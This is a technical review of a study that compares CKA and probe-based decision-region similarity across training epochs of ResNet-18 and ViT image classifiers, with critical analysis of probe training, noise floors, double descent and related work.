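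## The two measures applied to the same training runs

Sharon and Dar compared each layer of a network with itself at different training epochs, using CKA for every network and DRS for some.

### The training runs

They trained two main architectures, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. Their ResNet-18 has one convolutional layer, then four blocks of layers and a fully connected output layer. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer with 12 encoder blocks of equal width. They trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For CKA only, they also used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels.

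The runs lasted up to 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, 0.0001 for Adam and 0.001 for the SGD runs that have DRS results. Lowering the rate on a schedule would have slowed every layer at once, which could look like a transition in learning. With Adam on CIFAR-10, both architectures began to fit their training data perfectly around epoch 1,000, so about three quarters of the training came after that. In some runs, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images had false labels.

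The table shows which measures are available for the main runs without false labels in the 2025 version.

| Network and data | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | CKA and DRS | CKA and DRS |
| ResNet-18 on SVHN | CKA and DRS | CKA and DRS |
| ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 | CKA and DRS | CKA and DRS |
| ViT-B/16 on SVHN | CKA | CKA |

The seventh DRS run, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam and 20 per cent false labels, is the only one with label noise. The summary table in the 2025 version lists DRS for only six of its 22 settings because it omits ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, which is in the appendix figures. With these seven runs, the two measures can be compared across optimizers on both datasets for ResNet-18, but on only one dataset for ViT.

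### Reading an epoch-by-epoch heatmap

For each layer, Sharon and Dar draw a square heatmap with training epochs along both axes. The colour of a cell gives the similarity between the layer at one epoch and the same layer at another. These invented values for five epochs show the main patterns:

| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
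| **10** | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **100** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| **1,000** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **4,000** | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each epoch with itself, and the table is symmetric. Epochs 10 and 100 are similar to each other, as are epochs 1,000 and 4,000, but similarity between the two pairs is low. On a heatmap, the pairs would appear as two bright squares along the diagonal, which Sharon and Dar call similarity blocks, with a transition between them. In the row for epoch 0, which compares the untrained network with each epoch, similarity falls to 0.50 and then rises to 0.80, so the layer first moves away from its random initial state and later becomes more like it again.

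The axes are logarithmic, so a small square in the top right corner can cover most of the training run. On an axis from 1 to 4,000 epochs, the last 3,000 take up only about a sixth of the length.

The 2025 version divides training into three phases. The last begins when the network starts to fit its training data perfectly, which is visible in the training error alone. Sharon and Dar placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand, using the CKA diagrams, so the CKA heatmaps aren't independent evidence for that boundary. A DRS heatmap with a transition at the same epoch would support it. A rule for placing the boundary, such as choosing the epoch that gives the highest average similarity within the resulting blocks, would make the phases easier to compare between networks.

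### Phases in the CKA heatmaps

The main conclusions of the 2025 version are that the phases are more distinct in ViT than in ResNet, and more distinct in training with SGD than with Adam. The layers also change in step with one another in ViT but not in ResNet.

For ResNet-18 with 20 per cent label noise, the first three blocks have long similarity blocks that seem unaffected by the start of perfect fitting. The fourth block and the output layer have shorter similarity blocks that seem more closely tied to the start of perfect fitting. Near the end of training, the output layer enters a small similarity block that is very unlike everything before it. In ViT, encoder blocks at various depths enter a new similarity block at around epoch 1,000, with or without label noise. This pattern is clearest in the deep blocks.

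One possible reason the ViT layers are so synchronized is that each encoder block adds its output to a running vector of fixed width, so a large component that appears in an early block can persist through all the later ones. Since CKA gives most weight to the largest components, a change in that component could show up in every layer at once, even if the layers otherwise changed at different times. Recomputing CKA without the dominant images, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would help test this.

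The difference between optimizers has a plausible explanation too. When a network fits its training data perfectly and its loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so the layers nearly stop changing, which would produce a bright square at the end of the heatmap. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so it can keep taking large steps. But the Adam and SGD runs also used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference. Testing several learning rates for each optimizer would separate the two effects.

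### The first layer and its random initial state

The oddest CKA result was for the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 trained with Adam. Late in training, the layer's representations were more similar to those of the untrained network than to those from epochs that came before perfect fitting and had low test error. Their CKA with the initial state was close to 1, but all the values for this layer were high, so the differences were small.

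The effect depended on network width. In runs with 20 per cent label noise, Sharon and Dar varied the number of filters in the first layer and scaled the later blocks to match. Networks with 32 and 42 filters fitted their training data perfectly but did not drift back towards the initial state. With 52 filters, the first layer behaved more like that of the standard 64-filter network. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made a standard network behave like a narrower one and lowered the first layer's CKA by a few percentage points. SGD gave a somewhat different pattern, though the layer's CKA stayed very high.

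The drift also disappeared when Sharon and Dar raised Adam's epsilon to 0.01. Epsilon is a small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. For a weight whose gradient $g$ stays the same from step to step, the size of the update is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take $\eta = 0.0001$ and a tiny gradient of $10^{-6}$. With the usual epsilon of $10^{-8}$ the weight moves by about $0.0001$ per step, almost as far as it would with a gradient of 1. With an epsilon of 0.01 it moves by about $10^{-8}$, roughly 10,000 times less. A larger epsilon thus stops Adam from amplifying very small gradients, and this makes it likely that the late drift comes from the amplification. It would be harder to explain if the drift were a general consequence of fitting the training data perfectly.

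The layer becomes more like a random layer in general and does not have to recover its original weights, so "return" is a slightly misleading word. In the 2024 version, Sharon and Dar also compared the trained layer with a different random initialisation that was not used in the run. CKA with this initialisation was only 1 to 3 per cent lower than with the layer's own initial state.

A short calculation shows why random first layers resemble one another. In this version of ResNet-18 no nonlinearity comes before the first layer's output, so the layer is linear in the pixels. Each filter $w_c$ has 27 weights, for a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. If $p_s(x)$ is the patch of image $x$ at position $s$, the inner product between the layer's activations for two images is

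$$K(x,x') = \sum_s p_s(x)^\top\Big(\sum_c w_c w_c^\top\Big)\,p_s(x').$$

For many independent random filters with weights of equal variance, the matrix in brackets is close to a multiple of the identity. The expression is then nearly proportional to the inner product of the raw pixels, whatever the network's initial random weights. If Adam's amplified updates act like random noise on the filters, they would also push the matrix toward a multiple of the identity. The approximation improves gradually with the number of filters, so in 27 dimensions it is better with 64 filters than with 32. This fits the effect of width, but a gradual improvement would not by itself produce a change of behaviour between 42 and 52 filters.

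The same formula suggests caution about another claim in the 2024 version. Chowers and Weiss had found in 2023 that trained first layers across architectures and datasets share a typical energy spectrum, meaning the strength with which the filters respond to each principal component of image patches, and that this spectrum is very different from the random one. Sharon and Dar say that their high CKA values disprove the generality of this finding, probably because they trained for much longer. But CKA can stay high while the spectrum changes. Suppose a random layer's responses to two components have variances of 100 and 1, and in the trained layer these are 100 and 10. CKA is then

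$$\frac{100\times 100 + 1\times 10}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+10^2}} \approx 0.996,$$

even though the variance of the second component has grown tenfold. Natural image patches do have a few dominant components, mostly to do with brightness. To contradict Chowers and Weiss, one would need to measure the energy spectrum itself after 4,000 epochs.

### Where DRS agrees and where it differs

In the two ResNet-18 runs of the 2024 version, the first layer's similarity to its random initial state, as measured by DRS, also rose as the network approached and reached perfect fitting. DRS and CKA use very different inputs and calculations, so their agreement on the direction of the change makes it less likely that the drift is an artefact of CKA alone.

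The two measures differ on how similar the first layer is to its random state and how long the similarity lasts. DRS values for the first layer covered a wider range than the CKA values, which Sharon and Dar take as a sign that the layer does change significantly. In the DRS heatmaps, the similarity to the random state was also temporary, and the first layer's probe had moved away from that state by the end of training. According to CKA, the layer was still close to its random state at that point.

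The wider range of DRS is weaker evidence than it seems. A CKA of 0.95 and a DRS of 0.7 are on different scales, and there is no established way to convert a fall in one into a fall in the other. CKA stays high because all first layers receive the same pixels, whereas DRS can fall whenever two probes place their borders differently. Some of that difference may come from training the probes rather than from the layer, which is a particular concern for a layer that is linear in the pixels.

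The two measures gave broadly similar results for the deeper layers. Both gave lower similarity between epochs in the run with 20 per cent label noise than in the run without it, and the difference in CKA was clearest in the fourth block and the output layer. ViT behaved differently from ResNet under both measures.

Sharon and Dar judged the agreement by comparing heatmaps by eye. Computing the rank correlation between the two scores for each layer, across all pairs of epochs that have both scores, would quantify the agreement. Pairs of neighbouring epochs should be left out or analysed separately, because both measures score them as highly similar, which would raise the correlation without telling us much.

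The fragmentation scores in the 2025 version cover ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ViT on CIFAR-10, all without label noise. They can help explain a low DRS. If the number of fragments is the same at two epochs but DRS is low, the borders have probably moved without breaking the regions into more pieces. If the number has also risen, small patches have appeared.

The first layer of ResNet-18 is linear, so its probe can produce at most ten fragments per plane, a limit that later layers don't have. The first layer's regions can therefore change only when a few straight borders move, appear or disappear, and a large change in its DRS can't come from the regions becoming more complex. The fragmentation curves cover only runs without label noise, so they can't show whether regions break up during the double descent that label noise produces.

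### Double descent in the 2024 version

The 2024 version drew different main conclusions from overlapping data. It focused on perfect fitting and epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the network begins to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. Label noise makes this pattern much more likely. Sharon and Dar observed it in ResNet-18 with 20 per cent false labels but not without them.

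They concluded that the deeper layers change much more when double descent occurs. But the network with double descent also had to memorise roughly 10,000 false labels, which might require large changes in the deeper layers whether or not test error has a second descent. A run with label noise but no double descent would show whether the noise or the double descent matters.

Sharon and Dar also plotted the test error of each layer's probe over training. In the run with label noise, only the probe on the fourth and deepest ResNet block showed a significant double descent. They take this as a sign that double descent depends crucially on the deeper layers and their fine-grained features.

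An alternative explanation is that the deepest block's probe shows double descent simply because it resembles the network's own output layer. A classifier's test error usually peaks when the classifier is only just able to fit its noisy training labels. The deepest block feeds directly into the output stage, so training pushes it to make the false labels linearly readable. The early layers don't make them linearly readable, so their probes may never get near this peak. The early layers could therefore contribute to double descent without their probes showing it. Measuring each probe's training error on the false labels would help to test this explanation.

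In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write a network as $f(x) = W\phi_\theta(x)$, where $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $W$ is the output layer. They distinguish representation learning, which changes $\phi_\theta$, from readout calibration, which changes $W$. At different points in training, they train a new probe on $\phi_\theta$ and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the probe is much more accurate, the representation contains class information that the network's own readout does not use.

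In an example of double descent with label noise, the probe was more accurate than the network on both training and test images, measured on correct labels. The probe's test accuracy levelled off while the network's was falling. The representation also got worse, because its critical dimension rose, which means the classes had become harder to separate. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions to which the activations can be reduced while leaving an even chance that a linear boundary separates the classes. Removing the label noise removed the double descent and these symptoms.

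Chou and colleagues therefore agree with Sharon and Dar that the representation near the output changes during double descent, but they attribute part of the fall in accuracy to the readout. They also trained their probe for 200 epochs, with strong weight decay to discourage it from memorising labels, while Sharon and Dar trained theirs for ten epochs. Whether a probe shows double descent may depend on such choices. Chou and colleagues analyse only the last hidden layer, so their results don't show whether earlier layers deteriorate as well.

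Neither kind of heatmap shows whether a layer has become better or worse for the task. A low similarity between epochs 100 and 1,000 shows only that the layer has changed. To track whether the change helps, Chou and colleagues measure the alignment between the last layer's neural tangent kernel and the labels. The neural tangent kernel describes how a training step on one input affects the output for another. For the last layer it reduces to the Gram matrix of $\phi_\theta$, and the alignment is the CKA between that matrix and a similarity matrix built from the labels. The alignment fell as test accuracy fell. During the recovery, the alignment with the noisy training labels rose above the alignment with the correct ones. Sharon and Dar could compute the same quantity for every layer from activations they already have, once with the correct labels and once with the false ones.

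Chou and colleagues' other main subject is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and abruptly, starts to do well on test data. Across several tasks, roughly 5 to 50 per cent of the total fall in critical dimension on test data came before test accuracy began its sudden rise. A network's outputs can therefore change abruptly after its representation has changed gradually. The same could happen with a probe, since its label flips only when one score overtakes another. A sharp transition in a DRS heatmap is therefore not enough to show that the layer itself changed abruptly.

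### From the 2024 version to the 2025 version

The 2024 version already contained the observations behind the 2025 conclusions, but as side remarks. It reports that ResNet-18 has clearer similarity blocks with SGD than with Adam and that ViT has clearer ones than ResNet. The revision added runs on SVHN and more runs with SGD, made architecture and optimizer the main subject, and put the heatmaps for label noise in the appendix. The two sets of conclusions are compatible. The SVHN runs are a better test of the 2025 conclusions than the CIFAR-10 runs that first suggested them.

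Some smaller differences and inconsistencies matter to anyone repeating the work. The 2024 version's probe formula includes an offset for each class, which the later version omits. For one SGD run without momentum, the 2024 version gives a learning rate of 0.01 in its summary table and 0.1 in the figure caption. It also describes the run with weight decay as having no label noise in one place and 20 per cent label noise in another. The label noise discrepancy affects the interpretation, because the effect of weight decay on the first layer is only clear if the comparison network was trained on the same labels.

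### How far the comparison can be trusted

Sharon and Dar also computed the two measures on different images. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,048 test images for CKA and planes through training images for DRS. The networks had fitted those training images perfectly by the later epochs, and the probes had been trained on them too. Neither had been trained on the test images. A disagreement between CKA and DRS could therefore come from the choice of images, as well as from the target, the hard labels, the probe training or the blending of images.

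The simplest way to narrow down the causes of the disagreement is to compute CKA on a few thousand of the plane points that DRS already uses. If CKA then also showed the first layer departing late from its random state, the inputs would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the probes or the labels.

It is also unclear how Sharon and Dar estimated CKA. The formula in the 2024 version uses the ordinary, biased HSIC. Yet they say they took technical methods from torch-cka, and the package's PyPI description, *PyTorch Model Compare*, gives a minibatch version of CKA with an unbiased HSIC estimator. GreatX, a graph neural network library whose CKA code is based on the same package, also uses the unbiased estimator and normalises only after computing the HSIC terms. Sharon and Dar instead describe averaging the CKA score over four batches of 512 images. They may have changed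 the procedure or described it loosely, and only their code could show which.

If Sharon and Dar used the biased formula, two unrelated representations with ten effective directions each would score about 0.02 on a batch of 512, and two with a hundred each would score about 0.16. The bias would hardly affect a first layer with a few dominant components. In a deeper layer, a change in the number of effective directions during training could raise or lower the scores even if the similarity between epochs stayed the same. Sharon and Dar report no significant difference when they used more images. That is reassuring if they used larger batches, but adding more batches of 512 would not reduce the bias.

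A more basic limitation is the number of runs. The 2024 version lists one trained network per setting, with no repeats from other random weights. Each heatmap covers thousands of epochs of a single run, so it can't show how much the epoch of a transition varies between runs. The 2025 version uses CKA to compare separately trained networks, but each pair has one network trained with Adam and one with SGD, so the pairs can't show the variation within one setting.

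This is less of a problem for the broad patterns, because Sharon and Dar looked for them in several settings. For instance, the differences between optimizers can be checked on two architectures and two datasets. It is more of a problem for the temporary return of the first layer in DRS. The evidence for that return in the 2024 version comes from two ResNet-18 runs with the same optimizer and dataset, and the contrast with CKA depends on the last part of training. Repeating one ResNet-18 run three or four times, with a new set of probes each time, would show whether the return reliably ends before training does.

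## How the training of the probe changes the result

DRS compares two layers through probes trained on them, so its value depends on that training. In the 2024 version, Sharon and Dar wrote that their probes have the advantage of being insensitive to neuron order, rotations and uniform scaling, apart from some randomness in training. CKA has exactly these invariances. The 2025 version omits the claim about the probes, which is only partly true of the ones they trained.

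Applying an invertible linear map $A$ to every activation vector $h$ doesn't change which classifiers the probe can represent, because weights $WA^{-1}$ give the same scores on $Ah$ as $W$ gives on $h$. But training produces only one of these classifiers, and DRS stays at 1 only if training on $Ah$ produces the same one as training on $h$.

### Probes trained to the optimum

If the probe's weights are not penalized, the cross-entropy loss depends on them only through the scores of the training images. If training on $h$ reaches the lowest possible loss at $W^*$, then $W^*A^{-1}$ gives the lowest possible loss on $Ah$, because the scores are identical.

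This argument requires the loss to have exactly one optimum. If the classes are linearly separable, meaning that some weights score the correct class highest for every training image, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. If the training activations leave some directions unused, the optimum is not unique, because the weights along those directions are arbitrary and can still affect new inputs. When neither problem arises, no invertible linear map changes the probe's predictions. Stretching one neuron, which lowered CKA to 0.49 in the earlier example, would leave DRS at 1.

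A penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the squared weights guarantees a unique optimum but removes some of this invariance. If $A$ is a rotation, $WA^{-1}$ incurs the same penalty as $W$, so the predictions don't change. If $A$ multiplies one neuron's activations by ten, the matching weight is a tenth as large and its penalty is a hundredth as large, so the trained probe relies on that neuron more than before.

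Uniform scaling matters too. Multiplying all activations by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$, so if a layer's activations triple during training, a probe with a fixed $\lambda$ gets a ninth of the penalty it had earlier. Dividing each layer's activations by their root-mean-square size before training the probe solves this. (Harvey and colleagues' derivation of CKA uses a penalty on squared weights as well, but CKA's normalisation removes the overall scale.)

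### Gradient descent on separable data

Separable activations are common in the runs that Sharon and Dar studied. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the activations in its last hidden layer are separable, because its output layer separates them. A probe can also usually fit any labels when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, by the dimension argument from Kornblith and colleagues.

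On separable data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training points as far as possible from the boundary. For several classes, this classifier solves

$$\max_{\lVert W\rVert \le 1}\;\min_{i,\;c\neq y_i}\;(w_{y_i} - w_c)\cdot h_i,$$

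where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$. A rotation preserves both the norm of $W$ and the scores, and uniform scaling multiplies every margin by the same number. Neither changes the labels that the maximum-margin classifier gives.

Stretching one neuron's activations can change how a trained probe labels inputs. Suppose that two cats have activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), two dogs have (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and a two-class probe without an offset labels an input cat when its score is positive. The maximum-margin weights point along (1, 1). If the second neuron's activations grow tenfold and the probe is retrained, its new maximum-margin weights are equivalent to weights along (1, 50) on the original activations. An input originally at (3, −1) changes from cat to dog, although both probes label all four training points correctly.

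Convergence to the maximum margin is extremely slow. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A probe that stops earlier is still invariant to rotation if its starting weights favour no direction. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) explain in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that each gradient step rotates with the data, so the predictions match at every step. With random starting weights, they match on average over the seeds but not for each seed. However, stopping early removes the invariance to scaling. Multiplying the activations by $c$ changes the scores as if the learning rate had been multiplied by $c^2$, so a probe on larger activations is further along in its training when it stops.

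### Adam stopped after ten epochs

Sharon and Dar trained their probes with Adam for ten epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps depend on the axes that the neurons define. Li and colleagues list Adam as unaffected only by reordering the inputs or flipping their signs.

Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, shows why. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that a two-class probe starts from zero weights and the loss falls fastest along (3, 1). One step of gradient descent gives weights along (3, 1), whereas one step of sign descent gives weights along (1, 1). If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, the direction (3, 1) becomes $(\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$. Sign descent again moves along (1, 1), which is now the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. For an input at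 (1, −2), the sign descent score is −1 before the rotation and positive after it, so the predicted label changes. With gradient descent, the score is positive both times.

Rotating the data can greatly change the decision boundary that Adam learns in a network with a hidden layer. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) reports simulations with a two-layer ReLU network in which Adam learned a curved boundary on the original data but a straight one after a rotation of less than six degrees. The straight boundary was further from the best possible boundary than the one gradient descent learned. The effect on linear probes may be much smaller, because their boundaries are always straight in activation space.

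Training a probe with Adam for longer would not necessarily restore the invariance to rotation. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that on separable data Adam approaches a maximum-margin classifier that limits the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares. Rotation can change the largest weight. For example, rotating the weights (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives $(0, \sqrt2)$, which has the same sum of squares but a larger maximum. The proof assumes a decreasing learning rate and leaves out Adam's epsilon. In the paper's experiments with epsilon included, the weights eventually shifted towards the ordinary maximum margin, but only after unrealistically long training.

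Uniform scaling also affects a probe whose training stops early. When the activations grow by a factor $c$, Adam's steps stay about the same size, but each step changes the scores $c$ times as much. The table compares the four cases.

| How the probe is trained | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by uniform scaling? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a unique optimum, no penalty, non-separable data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
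| To the optimum with a squared-weight penalty | Yes | Only if the penalty is rescaled | No |
| Gradient descent on separable data, in the limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam, stopped early | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | No |

Of the three invariances in the 2024 claim, the actual procedure has only the one to neuron order, and only on average over random starting weights. One could easily measure how much the lack of invariance to rotation and scaling matters. For rotation, this would mean applying a random rotation to one layer's activations, training a new probe and computing DRS against the original. For scaling, the same test could be run with the activations multiplied by three instead. Training the probe by gradient descent on normalised activations would avoid most of the problem.

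### A first layer that is linear in the pixels

The first layer of ResNet-18 is the hardest case for DRS, because a probe on that layer may be able to compute exactly the same classifiers at every epoch. The following derivation is this report's own.

The raw output of this layer is linear in the pixels because Sharon and Dar used a pre-activation ResNet, in which normalisation and ReLU come at the start of each block. DagsHub's *preact resnet*, a port of the public code that their implementation goes back to, has this structure. Writing the image as a vector $x$ of 3,072 pixel values and the convolution at epoch $t$ as a matrix $C_t$, the activations are $h = C_t x$ and the probe's scores are

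$$W h = W C_t\, x = V x, \qquad V = W C_t.$$

Every probe on this layer is therefore a linear classifier of the pixels. The converse holds if $C_t$ is injective, meaning that different images always give different activations. Then some matrix $C_t^{+}$ satisfies $C_t^{+}C_t = I$, and the probe weights $W = VC_t^{+}$ reproduce any pixel classifier $V$. Each filter has 27 weights, so $C_t$ is injective if 27 of the 64 filters are linearly independent, because their outputs at a position then determine all 27 pixel values in the patch. Random filters almost certainly meet this condition, and trained filters fail it only if every set of 27 is exactly linearly dependent.

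An unpenalised probe at any epoch thus minimises the same loss over the same set of pixel classifiers. If the optimum is unique, fully trained probes give the same label to every input, including blended images, and DRS is 1 between any two epochs, even between the random initial layer and the layer after 4,000 epochs. The probe's weights $W$ aren't unique, because the layer has 65,536 neurons but only 3,072 independent directions, but this doesn't affect the labels, which depend only on $V$.

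The optimum is unique if the training images span all pixel directions and no linear classifier separates them, even partly. Such separation is very unlikely in CIFAR-10. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can typically reproduce a random split of up to about $2d$ points, which is roughly 6,000 for CIFAR-10 pixels, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. Real classes are easier to separate than random ones, but linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels still make many errors.

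Under these assumptions, the changes that Sharon and Dar found in the first layer's DRS reflect incomplete probe training. They may still carry information about the layer. If a probe starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent, each step changes the pixel classifier by

$$V \leftarrow V - \eta\, G\, C_t^\top C_t,$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $V$. The filters affect only how quickly the probe learns each pixel direction, through $C_t^\top C_t$. The same matrix determines the layer's Gram matrix, and so its CKA. An early-stopped probe on this layer is therefore partly a measure of geometry. This could help explain why DRS and CKA both showed the layer drifting back towards a random state, and it makes their agreement weaker as independent confirmation. Adam adds a further dependence on the individual filters.

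All this depends on which tensor the probes received, which neither version specifies. The notation gives the probe one weight per class for each neuron in the layer, which suggests flattened activations. Averaging each channel over the image would not fix the measure, because the pooled outputs would be linear functions of the same 27 patch averages at every epoch. A ReLU before the probe would invalidate the derivation. The maps of the first layer's decision regions in the 2025 version allow a quick check. A linear layer produces straight borders, so curved borders would mean that a nonlinearity came before the probe. A more direct test is to train the first-layer probes for much longer. If DRS rises towards 1 for all pairs of epochs, the original differences came from stopping the probes' training early.

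### The noise floor

Two probes trained on the same layer can label the same input differently because they start from different random weights and receive the training images in a different order. Sharon and Dar don't report retraining their probes with new seeds. Their heatmaps can't show the effect of this randomness, because the diagonal compares a probe's labels with themselves, not with those of a second probe on the same layer.

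Adam's fixed step size may make a probe's class scores noisy in wide layers. If activations have a typical size of 1, one step of 0.0001 on each of 65,536 weights can change a class score by up to about 6.5. With 64 pooled activations, the same step can change the score by at most 0.0064. A probe on flattened activations may therefore never fully converge, and some of the labels it assigns may depend on the last few batches.

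Measuring the noise takes at least two probes per epoch. Let $D_{tt}$ be the average DRS between probes trained on epoch $t$ with different seeds, and $D_{tt'}$ the average DRS between probes from epochs $t$ and $t'$. The noise floor at epoch $t$ is $1 - D_{tt}$. A useful quantity to report is the excess disagreement,

$$\Delta_{tt'} = \frac{D_{tt} + D_{t't'}}{2} - D_{tt'} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c\big(\pi_t(c\mid x) - \pi_{t'}(c\mid x)\big)^2,$$

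where $\pi_t(c\mid x)$ is the probability, over seeds, that a probe from epoch $t$ gives input $x$ the label $c$. The second form follows by expanding the square. It shows that the excess is zero exactly when retraining gives the same distribution of labels at both epochs.

For example, suppose retrained probes agree on 92 per cent of points at epoch 100 and on 88 per cent at epoch 1,000, while probes from different epochs agree on 85 per cent. The raw DRS suggests that 15 per cent of the sampled space changed label. Retraining alone accounts for 10 points of that, the average of 8 and 12, which leaves an excess disagreement of 5 points. Without this correction, a period in which the probes are merely noisier would appear as a dark band in a heatmap, as if the layer were changing quickly.

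Repeating the probe training with different seeds need not take much more compute, because several probes can share one pass of the plane points through the network. Even three seeds at a dozen epochs would show whether the noise is small enough to ignore. Using the same seed at every epoch is not a substitute, because it hides the variation while the result still depends on that seed.

The noise floor is also a test of whether probe training has finished. The cross-entropy loss of a linear probe is convex, so different seeds can't lead to different local minima. If the optimum is unique, disagreement between seeds means that the probes have not converged. In very wide layers, however, probes can disagree even after they converge, because gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all training activations, and this part can affect the labels of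 blended images. Starting from zero weights removes this part.

### Offsets and training length

DRS ignores a constant shift in the activations if the probe has an offset, but may not if the probe lacks one. CKA always ignores such shifts because it centers the activations. Suppose one neuron gives −1 for cats and 1 for dogs. A two-class probe without an offset can separate them, but not if the activations shift to 2 and 4, because it gives all positive values the same label. In a large layer, the problem is less severe because a neuron that is nearly constant over the images can stand in for the missing offset. The two versions of the probe formula differ in whether they include an offset, so anyone repeating the work should try both.

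Probe training has no standard length. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, also uses linear probes without offsets, but trains them with Adam for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. That is twenty times as many epochs as Sharon and Dar used, at ten times the learning rate. With longer training, however, the probe may learn the task itself. *Reason to Rote* calculates that, for one digit of an addition problem, a probe could reach 50 per cent accuracy just by memorising which pairs of input digits go with which answer. It therefore also uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations and needs no training.

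### Other labels and control labels

A probe is defined by its target labels as well as its optimizer. For example, CIFAR-10's ten classes can be grouped into animals and vehicles. If two probes disagree mostly about cats and dogs, merging their predicted labels into "animal" and "vehicle" will raise DRS sharply. Merging can never lower DRS, because labels that matched before still match. If DRS stays low after merging, the probes also disagree about the broad categories.

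Runs with label noise also require choosing whether to train the probes on the correct labels or on the partly false ones that the network learned from. Sharon and Dar do not specify which they used. A probe trained on the noisy labels partly measures how well the layer supports memorisation. Training one probe on each set of labels would separate this from changes in how the layer represents the true classes.

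In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed testing probes on language models with control tasks, which assign each word type a random label that a probe can only memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both tasks is powerful enough to succeed without linguistic structure in the representation.

One could build a control for DRS by giving each training image a fixed random class, training probes on these labels at every epoch and comparing their regions on the same planes. This would be roughly a hard-label counterpart of CKA, which is an average over readouts of random targets. If the control DRS rose and fell with the ordinary DRS, the changes would probably reflect the layer's general geometry. If only the ordinary DRS changed, the changes would be more specific to the classes. Each score would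 need its own noise floor, since probes trained on random labels are likely to be less stable between the training images.

### Probes without a loss function

A probe can be built without minimising a loss. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduced the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC) to study networks trained on data with some false labels. For each class, MASC constructs a subspace through the origin, spanned by the principal components that account for 99 per cent of the variance in that class's activations. It then assigns a new input to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the input's activation vector.

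Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, proved that MASC is a quadratic classifier. If $p_1^c, \dots, p_k^c$ are the components for class $c$, the predicted label is

$$\arg\max_c\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,(h\cdot p_j^c)^2.$$

They also built a linear counterpart, VeLPIC, which represents each class by a single principal direction and picks the class with the largest projection. They compared MASC and VeLPIC with an ordinary linear probe, trained with Adam and cross-entropy for 20 epochs, on the same layers of several networks. All the probes were trained on the same partly false labels, but their test accuracy was measured on correct ones.

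The choice of probe changed how a layer's accuracy appeared to develop during training. As a network memorised its false labels, its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. In most networks, the ordinary probe's accuracy fell with it on at least one or two layers. MASC's accuracy in its best layers usually fell less steeply and levelled off at a higher value. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the ordinary probe does worse because it is trained to fit the false labels, whereas MASC and VeLPIC only summarise the activations of each class. Sharon and Dar's finding that only the deepest block's probe shows double descent may also depend on the kind of probe.

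ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was the main exception among the networks. MASC clearly outperformed VeLPIC on the first two layers tested, where the ordinary probe did worse than VeLPIC at high levels of label noise. These layers may hold class information that no linear probe can read, but a better linear probe might exist. With 20 per cent label noise, the level that Sharon and Dar used, the ordinary probe beat VeLPIC on most layers. At higher noise levels, MASC on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 was more accurate than the trained network ever became.

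Ketha and Ramaswamy measured accuracy rather than agreement between decision regions, and the ranges they report come from three training runs of each network, not from repeated probes. But their methods could be used directly for DRS. MASC and VeLPIC use no random starting weights or batches, so their noise floor is zero. Both depend only on angles and principal components, so rotation and uniform scaling do not affect them, as needed for the 2024 claim. VeLPIC would keep the comparison linear. With MASC, DRS could detect changes in quadratic class information, but MASC's borders can be curved even on a linear first layer, so the limit of ten fragments per plane would no longer apply.

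## Where predictions are compared and how agreement is scored

DRS depends on which inputs the probes label and how matching labels are scored, even when the probes are perfectly trained. Sharon and Dar took both choices from Somepalli and colleagues. The inputs lie on planes through random triplets of training photographs, and the score is simply the fraction of points where the labels match.

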